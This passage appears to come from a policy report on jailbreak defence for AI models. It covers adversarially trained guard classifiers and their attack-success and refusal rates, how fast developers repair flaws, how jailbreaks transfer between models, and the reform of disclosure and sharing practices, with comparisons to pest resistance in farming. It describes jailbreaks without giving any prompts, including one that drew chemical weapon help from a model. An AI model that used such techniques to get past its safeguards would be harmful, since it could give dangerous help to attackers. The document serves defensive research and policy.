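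| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| WildGuard, trained on a fixed set of data | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| Guard from one attacker and one guard trained together | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Guard from four attackers and four guards trained together | 4.6% | 3.8% |

Training a single pair brought little improvement over WildGuard, while training a population roughly halved the success rate. The researchers explain that a single pair tends to settle on one strategy, after which neither side learns much more. The refusal figures come from only 250 safe prompts, so the three guards differ by only one or two prompts.

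As the attackers trained, their success rate against WildGuard, which stayed fixed, rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. The guard that had trained with them let through only 9.3% of the same prompts, but it had practised against those attackers. People may use ideas that none of the four attackers would have found, and training would not have penalised any kind of harm that the automated judge failed to recognise.

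Even at a success rate of 4.6%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 15 tries if attempts were independent. A guard of this kind would work better if the company also banned accounts that kept trying, or if another layer caught different attacks.

### How long repairs take in practice

Experiments show how fast a company could repair a safeguard, but published records of how fast companies do are hard to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, call for an independent body to publish how long repairs take for each model. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. He says developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee to act.

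Barton-Cooper had a worse experience when he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025. He included evidence that the company's model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the problem, but he had no way of knowing.

Other cases suggest that retraining may be the quickest part of a repair. The AI Security Institute couldn't verify OpenAI's final repair to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic expected to need weeks or months to refine Fable 5's biology classifier. A company that only wants to block one new attack can probably move faster, but it still has to confirm the report, test the update and check that honest users can still work.

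### Whether developers share a resource

AI developers share a resource the way farmers do only if carelessness at one company makes other companies' safeguards fail sooner. This could happen if attackers develop jailbreaks on a weak model and then use them on stronger ones. The FAR.AI test of July 2026 suggests that many jailbreaks transfer. Of the 500 that experts assembled, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least 116 (385 + 231 − 500) were therefore universal against both, which is at least half of those that were universal against Gemini.

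A technique perfected on Grok may therefore save an attacker work on Gemini, but no technique in the test was enough to produce a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A farmer has less protection from a careless neighbour, because moths that evolve resistance to a toxin on one farm are resistant to it on every other farm.

A company that learns of a jailbreak can also retrain its own classifier whatever its competitors do, whereas no single farmer can make moths susceptible again once resistant ones have taken over a district. A weak competitor may benefit a well-protected company by drawing attackers away. The comparison with a shared pasture therefore fits developers only loosely.

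The public, however, is exposed to whichever model has the weakest safeguards among those capable enough to do harm. If four companies offer models that could help with the same attack and three of them block every attempt, an attacker who can use the fourth still gets help. Stronger safeguards at the other three would make no difference to that attacker, though they would matter if the fourth model were much less capable. In farming, by contrast, a grower who plants a refuge does at least some good even if the neighbours plant none.

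Each company gains only part of the benefit of a safeguard, because most of the people it protects are not customers. Companies, like farmers, therefore have too little reason to invest, and outside pressure can help correct this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the US government shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic then set up an unusually open channel for reporting such jailbreaks. They attribute this change to the pressure. EPA's advisers similarly found that growers pay attention to how likely they are to be punished.

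### Reporting and sharing jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered outsiders a definite way to report jailbreaks. Both companies ran reward programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to be accepted into them. Participants signed agreements not to discuss their findings without permission, even after the company had fixed the problem. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws.

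Google says such programmes are the wrong tool because problems with a model's answers need long-term work by several kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Rapid Response supports this claim, at least for the attacks it tested. Other jailbreaks may be harder to fix, and a quick patch to a classifier may leave the model's underlying weakness in place.

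The secrecy agreements can also stop a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company from telling others whose models it affects. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks avoids this by letting anyone submit a finding without such an agreement and report it to other affected companies.

Companies also judge for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is, often by unpublished criteria. They have reasons to play down its severity, because a universal jailbreak harms their reputation and a written record could be used against them in court. Seed companies have a similar conflict of interest when they enforce refuge requirements on their own customers. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun to address the problem with a common scale for rating cyber jailbreaks.

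Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to accept reports all year, publish their criteria, narrow the secrecy agreements and regularly share jailbreak data. Eventually, they would like an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company at once. Their model is CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave each search for jailbreaks or lead people who do, so they would benefit from easier reporting, but they also know the existing channels first-hand.

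Sharing jailbreaks could be very valuable if one example is enough to retrain a classifier. A jailbreak that one company discovers could help others block similar attacks within days, before anyone has tried them on those companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, exchange such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to disclose how much they use the agreement.

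Publishing a jailbreak is riskier than reporting resistance in insects, because a full description of a jailbreak gives every reader the means to use it, whereas a bulletin about resistant moths in Gujarat doesn't make moths elsewhere resistant. Those readers could include terrorists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

They therefore propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, and wait until companies have repaired the flaw or a set period has passed before describing the method in general terms. This is a sensible compromise, though a general description can still help attackers if the repair blocks only the original wording.

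Companies also repair flaws at different speeds. If one needs two days and another needs 60, publishing the flaw after a month would expose the slower company's model. Waiting for the slowest company gives it little reason to hurry, while a fixed deadline pressures it to act but puts the public at some risk. For most software, a deadline of a few months has worked as a compromise. For a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, it would be safer to tell governments and all affected companies at once and keep the details of the method confidential while it still works on any capable model.
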